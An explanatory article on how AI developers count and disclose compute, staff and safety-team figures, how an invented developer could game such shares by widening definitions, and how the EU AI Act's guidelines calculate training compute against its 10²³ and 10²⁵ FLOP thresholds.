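# How AI developers define and disclose compute, staffing and safety-team sizes, and how the definitions can be gamed

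## What compute, staff and safety-team figures count

Companies that build large AI models publish figures for the computing power they use, the people they employ and the resources they give to safety work. Some governments attach legal duties to such quantities, and outside analysts estimate the ones that companies don't disclose. Most of these quantities have no agreed definition, so a precise-looking figure can mean quite different things depending on how the company or analyst counted.

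In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an account of how it divides its computing power, or "compute". Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development (R&D) in one sample week, 13 to 20 July. If R&D took half of Anthropic's total compute that week, and all the safety work fell within R&D, then safety's share of the total was 3 percent. For the R&D that AI agents carried out, the safety share was about 12 percent. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combined the two figures into a range of 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources and gave the purpose as safety monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*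 (2026) gave the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work, which conflicts with Raj's account.

### Compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computing, while FLOP per second measure a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips usually run below their listed speed, so anyone who calculates FLOP from chip time also has to assume a utilisation rate.

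Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. OpenAI's *AI and compute*, an early analysis of the trend, chose this measure over the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre because it was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It is hard to decide where training ends, because developers first pre-train a model on a very large dataset and then improve it in post-training, through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler found no standard method of measurement and recommended counting only pre-training, for three reasons. The known statistical relations between compute and performance are based on pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute in models from 2024 and earlier (14 percent in the largest case they cite, excluding a small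 robotics model). Other firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including fine-tuning would mean measuring the compute again each time. Yet they also report that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so post-training can have a large effect even when it uses few FLOP.

R&D compute is measured for a company over a period, while training compute is measured for a model. R&D compute includes the final training runs as well as the failed runs and many small experiments behind them. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) says that researchers have ideas and write code, and R&D compute runs the tests. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. With those exponents, doubling compute alone speeds progress up by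 about 37 percent, and doubling labour alone by about 46 percent. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but because progress in the model depends on both inputs, an outsider can learn little from a figure for compute or staff without the other.

Inference means running a model after training. Serving customers is inference and falls outside R&D. A company's own use of its models is harder to classify because it is also inference but is often for research. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026 and increasingly runs experiments. Rai also reports that the value of this internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Any figure for R&D compute now depends heavily on whether it includes internal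 inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that labels R&D, internal inference, external inference and monitoring separately.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, regardless of how powerful the chip is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, corrects for this in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by converting chips to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's listed speed on 8-bit numbers by the 1,979 trillion operations per second that Nvidia lists for its H100. One GB200 chip then counts as 2.53 H100s, and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about 0.66. By this measure, a thousand GPU-hours on GB200s represent almost four times as much computing as a thousand on Trainium2s. The conversion compares listed speeds, not speeds in actual use. It also depends on the number format, so comparing the A100's 16-bit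 speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would be misleading.

Some developers state their capacity in units of electric power instead. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. This could be the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole building, including cooling. In Epoch's model, the whole building draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much as the equipment. Epoch estimates a 90 percent probability that OpenAI meant only the equipment.

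A company can also report its compute at different stages between signing a contract and running a program. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure. From 2027, Anthropic can leave one of these, a lease from SpaceX, with 90 days' notice. Under the contracts it cannot cancel, it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) explains that the company must book much of that capacity years before it knows how much customers will need. Epoch assumes that chips go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records their sale, and even live chips may stand idle between jobs.

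Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a count of owned chips would put both developers near zero. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so a count of the chips Google owns would overstate the number available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

### People

Headcount is the number of employees on a given day. Full-time equivalents (FTE) measure working time, so two half-time employees make one FTE. The two measures differ when people split their time between kinds of work. Ten engineers who each spend one day a week on safety testing add ten to a safety team's headcount but only two FTE.

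Staff figures also depend on who is counted. Employees are on the payroll. Contractors work for an agency or for themselves, and may label data or probe models for weaknesses. Fellows are researchers whom a company funds for a fixed term without hiring them, often with access to its computers. A company that reports only employees leaves out the safety work of contractors and fellows, while one that includes them can report a larger safety staff without hiring anyone.

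The date of the count matters most when a company is growing fast. Rai reports that Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how much its safety staff grew. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over twelve months. Suppose a company has $6 billion in revenue in a year while its staff grows steadily from 1,000 to 3,000. Its revenue per employee is $6 million using the opening headcount, $3 million using the average and $2 million using the closing headcount.

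Staff cost figures also depend on what is counted. Anthropic told investors that the value of its internal use of Claude first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. It valued the usage at customer prices and left stock-based pay out of personnel expenses. Including stock-based pay would have raised the expenses, and valuing the usage at Anthropic's cost of running Claude would probably have lowered its value, so either change would probably have made the date later.

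A safety team is easy to count because it has a name, a manager and a list of members. Safety work is any work meant to reduce risk, wherever in the company it happens. A product engineer who builds a filter against dangerous requests does safety work outside the safety team, and a team member who spends a month on a product launch still counts towards the team's size. FTE spent on safety work would be more informative, but a company needs time records or a staff survey to measure it, and an outsider can check a list of team members far more easily.

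### The kinds of work called safety

At least four kinds of work are called safety. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers and users intend. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes the safety work in Anthropic's 6 percent as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model to do harm, for instance with classifiers that detect and block requests for help with weapons. Information security protects a company's systems and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and tampering. Trust and safety is an older term from internet platforms for enforcing a service's rules against fraud, harassment and other abuse. This work has a wide scope. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7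 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service.

These activities use people and compute in very different proportions. According to Raj, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. Security engineers and abuse investigators may need little AI compute. Automated monitoring uses much more compute relative to staff. In August 2026, Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any given time, and an online monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. If such a monitor is itself an AI model, it uses inference compute, which grows with the number of agents.

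A company's safety share depends on what is counted. On a log like Dean and Larsen's, which records monitoring separately from R&D, a safety share of R&D compute would exclude the monitors. A safety share of all compute could include them, and might then rise because the company was running more agents, even if safety research had not increased. A share of headcount would differ from both, particularly at a company with many security staff. Some work also improves both safety and capability. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that when compute served both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative.

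### Five choices behind a figure

Whoever produces a compute, staffing or safety-team figure chooses what to count, which unit, period and legal entity to use, and what total (the denominator) to compare it against.

A figure's meaning depends on whether it describes a moment or a period. Gigawatts at the end of a year describe capacity on one day. Safety's share of R&D compute over a week describes use, and a single large training run can change it. If safety work takes a steady 6 units a week and all R&D usually takes 100, the share is 6 percent, but it falls to 3 percent in a week when a large run pushes R&D to 200.

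It is easy to overlook which legal entity a figure covers, because the company's name seems to settle it. The registrant in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, is Anthropic, PBC. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those services and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch follows each company's accounting when deciding whether to count this compute, and thinks the choice may change its estimates by around 10 to 25 percent. The compute earns the developer money just as its own service does, which is a reason to count it, but the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. The boundary is even less clear for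 laboratories inside larger companies. Epoch tries to exclude the compute that Google and Meta use for core business such as recommending advertisements, but concedes that the two uses can't be cleanly separated.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's research, training and inference at 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Because the denominator is the world's compute, that percentage doesn't show how OpenAI divides its own resources. The term "AI R&D" can also stand for different totals. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. That definition excludes safety research with no effect on capability, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent makes sense only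 if the total includes such research.

| Figure | What it counts | Unit | Period | Entity | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Reuters) | Safety work, without work that serves capability equally | Share of compute | One week, July 2026 | Anthropic | Compute for AI R&D |
| 10–15% (Epoch AI) | Research, training and inference | Share of compute | End of 2025 | OpenAI | World's operational AI compute |
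| 1.9 GW (Epoch AI) | Computing capacity | Electric power, probably of equipment only | End of 2025 | OpenAI, probably without Microsoft's own services | None |
| $8.95 billion (The Indian Express) | Computing and infrastructure expenses | Dollars | January to June 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| $6.6 million (Mint) | Revenue | Dollars per employee | Twelve months | Anthropic | Employees |

### Who uses the figures

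How much a definitional error matters depends on how the figure is used. Regulators use training compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defend this use because developers can calculate compute cheaply and before release. They also argue that the exact method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of two equals six months of growth. Training compute is also useful to outside analysts because they can still estimate it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

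The public has less room for error when it judges a pledge to spend a given share on safety, since reclassifying one large capability project as safety could double a share of 6 percent. People who want to slow capability research in a way that others can check need the strictest definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, ask for a definition that still works when companies adjust or relabel their activities to escape it.

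## How a changed definition can keep a figure stable

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield employs 1,000 people in year 1, and 100 of them do safety research. It reports that 10 percent of its staff work on safety. By year 2 it has 2,000 employees, but only 90 do safety research. Larkfield now also counts its 110 security and moderation staff as safety staff, for a total of 200, and reports 10 percent again. Under the year 1 definition, the share would be 4.5 percent.

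Larkfield's compute figure can stay stable in the same way. In year 1 it uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety research, and in year 2 it uses 9 of 300. In year 2 it also counts the 9 units it spends on monitoring its AI agents, which brings the total to 18 of 300. The share therefore stays at 6 percent, when under the old definition it would have fallen to 3 percent.

| Larkfield (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
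|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety researchers | 100 | 90 |
| Security and moderation staff in the safety count | 0 | 110 |
| **Reported staff share** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Staff share on the year 1 definition | 10% | 4.5% |
| All compute (units) | 100 | 300 |
| Safety research | 6 | 9 |
| Monitoring in the safety count | 0 | 9 |
| **Reported compute share** | **6%** | **6%** |
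| Compute share on the year 1 definition | 6% | 3% |

Under the old definition, both shares fall by about half, but for different reasons. Larkfield lost a tenth of its safety researchers. It increased compute for safety research by 50%, but compute for everything else grew faster. Readers could not learn either fact from the reported percentages.

If the reported share is p, the new total is T and the original kind of work now amounts to S, a company must add pT − S of other work to keep the share level. For Larkfield's staff that is 0.10 × 2,000 − 90 = 110, and for its compute 0.06 × 300 − 9 = 9. The required addition rises with the total, so a steady share needs more explanation when a company is growing fast. If Larkfield grew fivefold, as Anthropic did in less than two years, and kept its 100 safety researchers, it would have to count 400 other people as safety staff to keep its 10%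 share.

### Other ways to move the share

A company can also raise a reported share by using a narrower total. Larkfield's 9 units of safety research compute are 3 percent of its 300 units, but 6 percent of its R&D compute if R&D uses only half of the 300. Its 90 safety researchers are 4.5 percent of all employees, but 10 percent of a technical staff of 900. The narrower total may well be the better one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report researcher headcount team by team and leave out marketing, legal and operations staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models. The choice of total misleads readers only if the company changes it between reports without saying so.

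Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure for an imaginary company shows how much a safety figure can vary with its definition. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of all compute, other R&D (which includes safety research) takes 4 percent, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4 percent. The company could describe its safety effort as 4 percent of all compute, 5.9 percent of R&D compute (4 out of 68), or 8 percent of all compute with the classifiers included.

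The choice of period also affects the figure. Suppose safety research takes 12 percent of Larkfield's compute in one week, perhaps because the company is testing a new model before release, and 4 percent in each of the other 51. If total compute is the same every week, the average for the year is (12 + 51 × 4) ÷ 52, or about 4.2 percent. A company that publishes only the best week reports almost three times its annual average, even though the published figure is correct. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole fortnight. The unusual week would then produce one report of 8 percent among 25 reports of 4 percent.

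Dual-purpose work, which improves both safety and capability, gives a company even more freedom. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, including 4 for pure safety research and 10 for dual-purpose work. The safety share is 4 percent if it counts none of the dual-purpose work, 9 percent if it counts half and 14 percent if it counts all of it. Dean and Larsen would accept only the 4 percent figure, because they class compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute. The company can raise the share further by dividing by R&D compute instead of total compute. If R&D takes 50 of the 100 units and includes all 14, the share becomes 28 percent, seven times the strictest figure for the same work.

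A company's GPU-hours can stay level while its computing rises, if it switches to faster chips. Suppose Larkfield uses 1,000 GPU-hours in year 1, all on Nvidia H100s, with 60 of them for safety. In year 2 it keeps the same totals but moves the 940 non-safety hours to GB200s, each of which counts as 2.53 H100s in Epoch AI's conversion. Safety still has 6 percent of the GPU-hours, but its share in H100-equivalents falls to 2.5 percent (60 out of about 2,438). Larkfield could also keep a promise to hold capabilities work at 940 GPU-hours while doing about two and a half times as much capabilities computing.

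A developer can also move work out of the count altogether. If Larkfield hands 1,100 jobs in customer support, data labelling and office services to a contractor, its 90 safety researchers become 10 percent of the remaining 900 employees. If it runs 150 of its 300 units of compute through an affiliate or a rented cloud that its own logs don't cover, its 9 units of safety research become 6 percent of the logged total. Epoch's estimates avoid part of this problem because they include rented capacity. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the attacks that worry them most, and want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does not do this. Outsourcing can also lower a safety figure, because a developer that pays an outside laboratory to test its models has fewer safety staff on its own payroll than one that does the same tests itself.

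Headcount has become a less reliable measure because AI agents now do some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Suppose Larkfield keeps 1,000 employees for two years, 100 of them in safety research, and in the second year its agents do as much work as another 1,000 people, 50 of them on safety. Safety is then 7.5 percent of the work (150 of 2,000) but still 10 percent of staff. Headcount could also understate safety's share of the work. In the week that Anthropic sampled in July 2026, safety took a larger share of the compute for agent-driven R&D than of R&D compute as a whole.

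The weak point in this calculation is the phrase "as much work as another 1,000 people", because there is no accepted way to convert agents into staff. Counting agents, such as the roughly 30,000 at Anthropic, doesn't provide one, and neither does counting their output. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the real gain in productivity is unclear.

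Chan and colleagues add that headcount may stay high or rise as long as some necessary tasks still need people, so a stable headcount is poor evidence that little has changed. They suggest reading it alongside other measures, including the share of R&D spending that goes on compute. If Larkfield's headcount and $200 million research payroll stay the same while its R&D compute bill rises from $200 million to $600 million, compute's share rises from 50 to 75 percent.

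### Gaming, reorganisation and drift

Larkfield's executives might have seen that the true figure was 4.5 percent, short of the 10 percent they had promised, and deliberately widened the safety category to include 110 more people whom they could plausibly count. That would be gaming, but it would not require a false statement, since security staff do reduce some risks.

But the same change could be honest. Perhaps someone tried to steal Larkfield's model weights, and the company responded by merging its security staff into its safety division. Including the monitoring compute is even easier to justify. If Larkfield had no agents in year 1, it had no monitoring to count, and the old definition neither included nor excluded it. A rule that shut out every new kind of safety work would make a company look worse for starting it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper,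 Bailey and Schreier (2025) have a similar concern about compute rules. They want accounting standards that leave less room for strategic gaming without discouraging responsible work on reducing risks.

An honest reorganisation can lower a figure as easily as raise it. If Larkfield moves 40 of its 100 safety researchers into product teams, where they carry on with the same work, its safety team shrinks to 60 even though the company does as much safety work as before. The reorganisations of OpenAI's safety teams make it similarly hard for outsiders to tell whether the amount of safety work has changed. Chan and colleagues also mention funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy as ordinary reasons for a company's research headcount to change.

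Larkfield could also reach the same 10 percent more slowly, without anyone deciding to change the definition. Suppose it tells 22 managers that the company needs to stay at 10 percent, and each manager has five people whose work is partly about safety. If every manager counts all five as safety staff, the count rises by 110, though each decision would be easy to defend on its own.

This kind of drift is an instance of Goodhart's law. The familiar version, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, claimed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, and three of them apply directly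 to resource figures.

The mildest form requires no misconduct. In the paper's simplest model, the measure equals the real quantity plus random error, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for a high error. Suppose real safety shares across the industry average 5 percent, and differences in counting add as much variation as the real differences. If both are independent and normally distributed, a developer that reports 11 percent will on average have a real share of 8 percent. An investor or job applicant who picks the company with the highest figure is therefore partly selecting for generous counting.

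Another is what they call metric manipulation, where someone sets the measure directly without changing what it stands for. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which has no effect on what the pupils have learned. Larkfield's reclassification is close to this, since it gave 110 people a new label but left them in the same jobs.

Another variety arises from incentives and is named after a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the reward gives the other party a new goal, moving the regulator's measure, in addition to the goals it already had. It then looks for anything that will move the measure, including things the regulator had assumed were fixed. If the measure is a safety share, the regulator probably assumed that the meaning of "safety"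 was fixed. Larkfield might be able to relabel 110 existing employees in a single meeting, whereas hiring 110 safety researchers might take a year.

Freezing the definition would stop the relabelling, but Larkfield would still have an incentive to reach 6 percent. It could do so by running large, uninformative tests that count as safety compute. The figure would then be accurate under that definition but a bad guide to how much useful safety work the company does.

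These pressures will grow if governments or companies turn reported shares into limits. Dean and Larsen consider a 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D. Their imaginary company, at 64 percent, would have to relabel 49 of every 100 units of compute to comply on paper, which would be hard for an auditor to miss. A company at 18 percent would need to relabel only 3. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the possibility of requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference during a pause. Companies would then have a reason to do as much as they could under the label of inference, for instance by collecting their models' answers to customers as training data. Dean and Larsen anticipate this and separate out the customer usage that feeds back into training, which raises their imaginary company's capabilities share from 64 to 66 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario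 Amodei, has conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Dean and Larsen also warn that misclassification and the use of external compute can both happen without explicit deception.

Companies are sometimes justified in changing a definition, because a measure can become less useful while its definition stays the same. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an example. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute and was a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities. Developers have since come to rely much more on other methods, such as training on synthetic data or on another model's outputs, and pre-training compute has become a worse guide. This can happen without anyone gaming the measure, and the remedy in this case is to update the definition.

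### Telling the explanations apart

The published 10 percent is the same whether Larkfield's executives planned the change, a merger caused it or 22 managers made it gradually without planning to. Readers also can't tell from the figure how much safety research Larkfield does. Ten percent of 2,000 employees is 200 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could be safety researchers. Outsiders have little to check the figure against. The New Indian Express illustrates the problem by comparison with arms control, where a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

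Absolute amounts would help if Larkfield broke them down by kind of work. A total alone would make things worse, because readers would see safety staff double from 100 to 200. With the breakdown, they would see 90 researchers and 110 security and moderation staff. They would also see that compute for safety research had risen from 6 units to 9, which neither the reported 6 percent nor the 3 percent under the old definition shows.

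The figure under the old definition shows how much of the result comes from the new one. If Larkfield published 4.5 percent next to its 10 percent, readers would know that 5.5 percentage points came from the wider category. To judge whether the wider category was reasonable, they would also need a list of what the company reclassified and what those people or machines were doing before.

With the list, readers can apply the new definition to the earlier year, which accountants call a restatement. Suppose 60 of the 110 security and moderation staff already worked for Larkfield in year 1. Under the new definition, the year 1 share was then 160 out of 1,000, or 16 percent. The share therefore fell under either definition, from 16 to 10 percent under the new one and from 10 to 4.5 percent under the old. If Larkfield instead hired all 110 in year 2, the share under the new definition was 10 percent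 in both years. Larkfield would have expanded security and moderation while its safety research shrank, and readers could judge that change for themselves.

None of these facts proves intent. Intent hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether safety research kept up with the company's growth, because the figure under the old definition is 4.5 percent either way. It matters more to a regulator deciding on a penalty, or to a reader deciding how far to trust next year's figure. The best evidence of intent is usually the order of events and the treatment of awkward cases. A company that wrote its new definition before counting, and also removed people whose work no longer fitted, is less likely to have chosen the definition for its result than one that saw the total first and then only added people to the category.

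## What the law requires developers to measure

A company that publishes a safety share can choose its own definitions, but lawmakers have to define any figure that carries legal duties. So far they have done this mainly for training compute. The EU's rules are the most detailed. California and New York also use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but neither state prescribes how to calculate it.

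### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks well and can be built into other companies' products. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that took less, because of its capabilities or impact.

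The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is lower, and it comes from the European Commission rather than the Act. The Commission set it in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based the number on eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the consultation draft had set the threshold at a tenth of that level. The Commission explains that some of its original examples came from academic and non-profit groups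 that trained models only for research, and that these were a poor guide to the models the Act is meant to cover.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can qualify even if it took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

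### What counts towards the total

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For the 10²³ test, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ test, they count the wider "cumulative" compute. The Act's recital 111 describes this as the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

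| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training that updates parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
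| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

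The legal total excludes research, so it is much narrower than R&D compute. If a laboratory uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on experiments that lead to a more efficient training method, and then 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the final run, its R&D compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the final run counts towards the threshold.

The legal total also includes some safety work along with capability work. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests counts because it updates the parameters, so a developer that did more of this safety training would report a larger total. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, doesn't count if it is purely diagnostic.

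In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and a colleague recommended that regulators count by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, and allow exclusions only on clear criteria. This is broader than the advice Heim and Koessler gave a year earlier, which was to count only pre-training. Like Epoch AI, the 2025 study's researchers found that pre-training had become a weaker guide to capability. They pointed to synthetic data, models that practise against themselves, and models that spend more time reasoning when they answer. That extra reasoning uses inference compute, which training totals don't include.

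The study bases its advice on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and the researchers say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. They still regard training compute as the best measure available before deployment, but would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They don't think it can track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level.

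### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, called the parent. The provider may leave the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total, but must include the compute used to generate any private training data with the parent. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating the data took 10²⁴ and training the smaller model took 2 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, although its abilities depend partly on a training run that used five times the threshold.

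The Commission interprets "model" broadly, which may limit the effect of this exclusion. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider develops downstream of that run is part of the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes this to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model are also general-purpose models. How the rule applies to systemic risk when a provider distils its own model is less clear, because the annex has no worked example of a parent model above 10²⁵ FLOP and a smaller model below that threshold.

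### Two methods of calculation

Providers can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

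In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10⁸ seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10²³.

The architecture-based method starts from the calculations that the model itself requires. In training, a network first processes the data to make a prediction (the forward pass) and then works backwards through its layers to find out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Total compute is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For a large, dense language model, where every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a simple approximation is

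C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. D includes repetition. One model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission uses about 10 trillion.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, trains a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The calculation is

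6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so the model is 10 percent under the systemic-risk threshold. Now suppose that some of the training text was synthetic, and that Larkfield generated it privately with another 300-billion-parameter model. Generating text needs only forward passes, or about two operations per parameter and token. If Larkfield generated 3.3 trillion tokens and threw most of them away, it used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cumulative total is then 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model is over the threshold.

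The hardware-based method should give a similar answer for the training run. If Larkfield used 5,000 H100s for 53 days, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation, the run used about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 45 percent utilisation it would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, so an error of five percentage points in the utilisation figure could move the training run alone over the 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to verify a provider's declared total. For example, Larkfield could not easily hide a large understatement of its token count if its records of chip time were accurate.

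Providers must count every operation equally, whatever the number format. An 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise and faster to perform. An H100's listed speed is about twice as high in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, so a provider that trained in 8-bit would have to use the higher peak speed in the formula.

### The 30 percent margin

A provider may use any method that, in its best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make some estimates before training is complete. The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if Larkfield reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the actual total could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵, which could be above or below the threshold.

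The threshold applies to the developer's best estimate, and the margin doesn't raise it to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Larkfield's best estimate is above 10²⁵, so it has to notify the Commission even though the actual total might be lower. Without the synthetic data, its estimate would have been 9 × 10²⁴, with a range of 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. It would then have had no duty to notify, although the actual total could still have exceeded 10²⁵.

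For a model whose actual total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, any estimate between about 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.57 × 10²⁵ is accurate enough. Two careful providers could therefore train identical models and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had crossed the threshold. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the Commission can at least find out why the two estimates differ.

### Notifying the Commission

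A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists.

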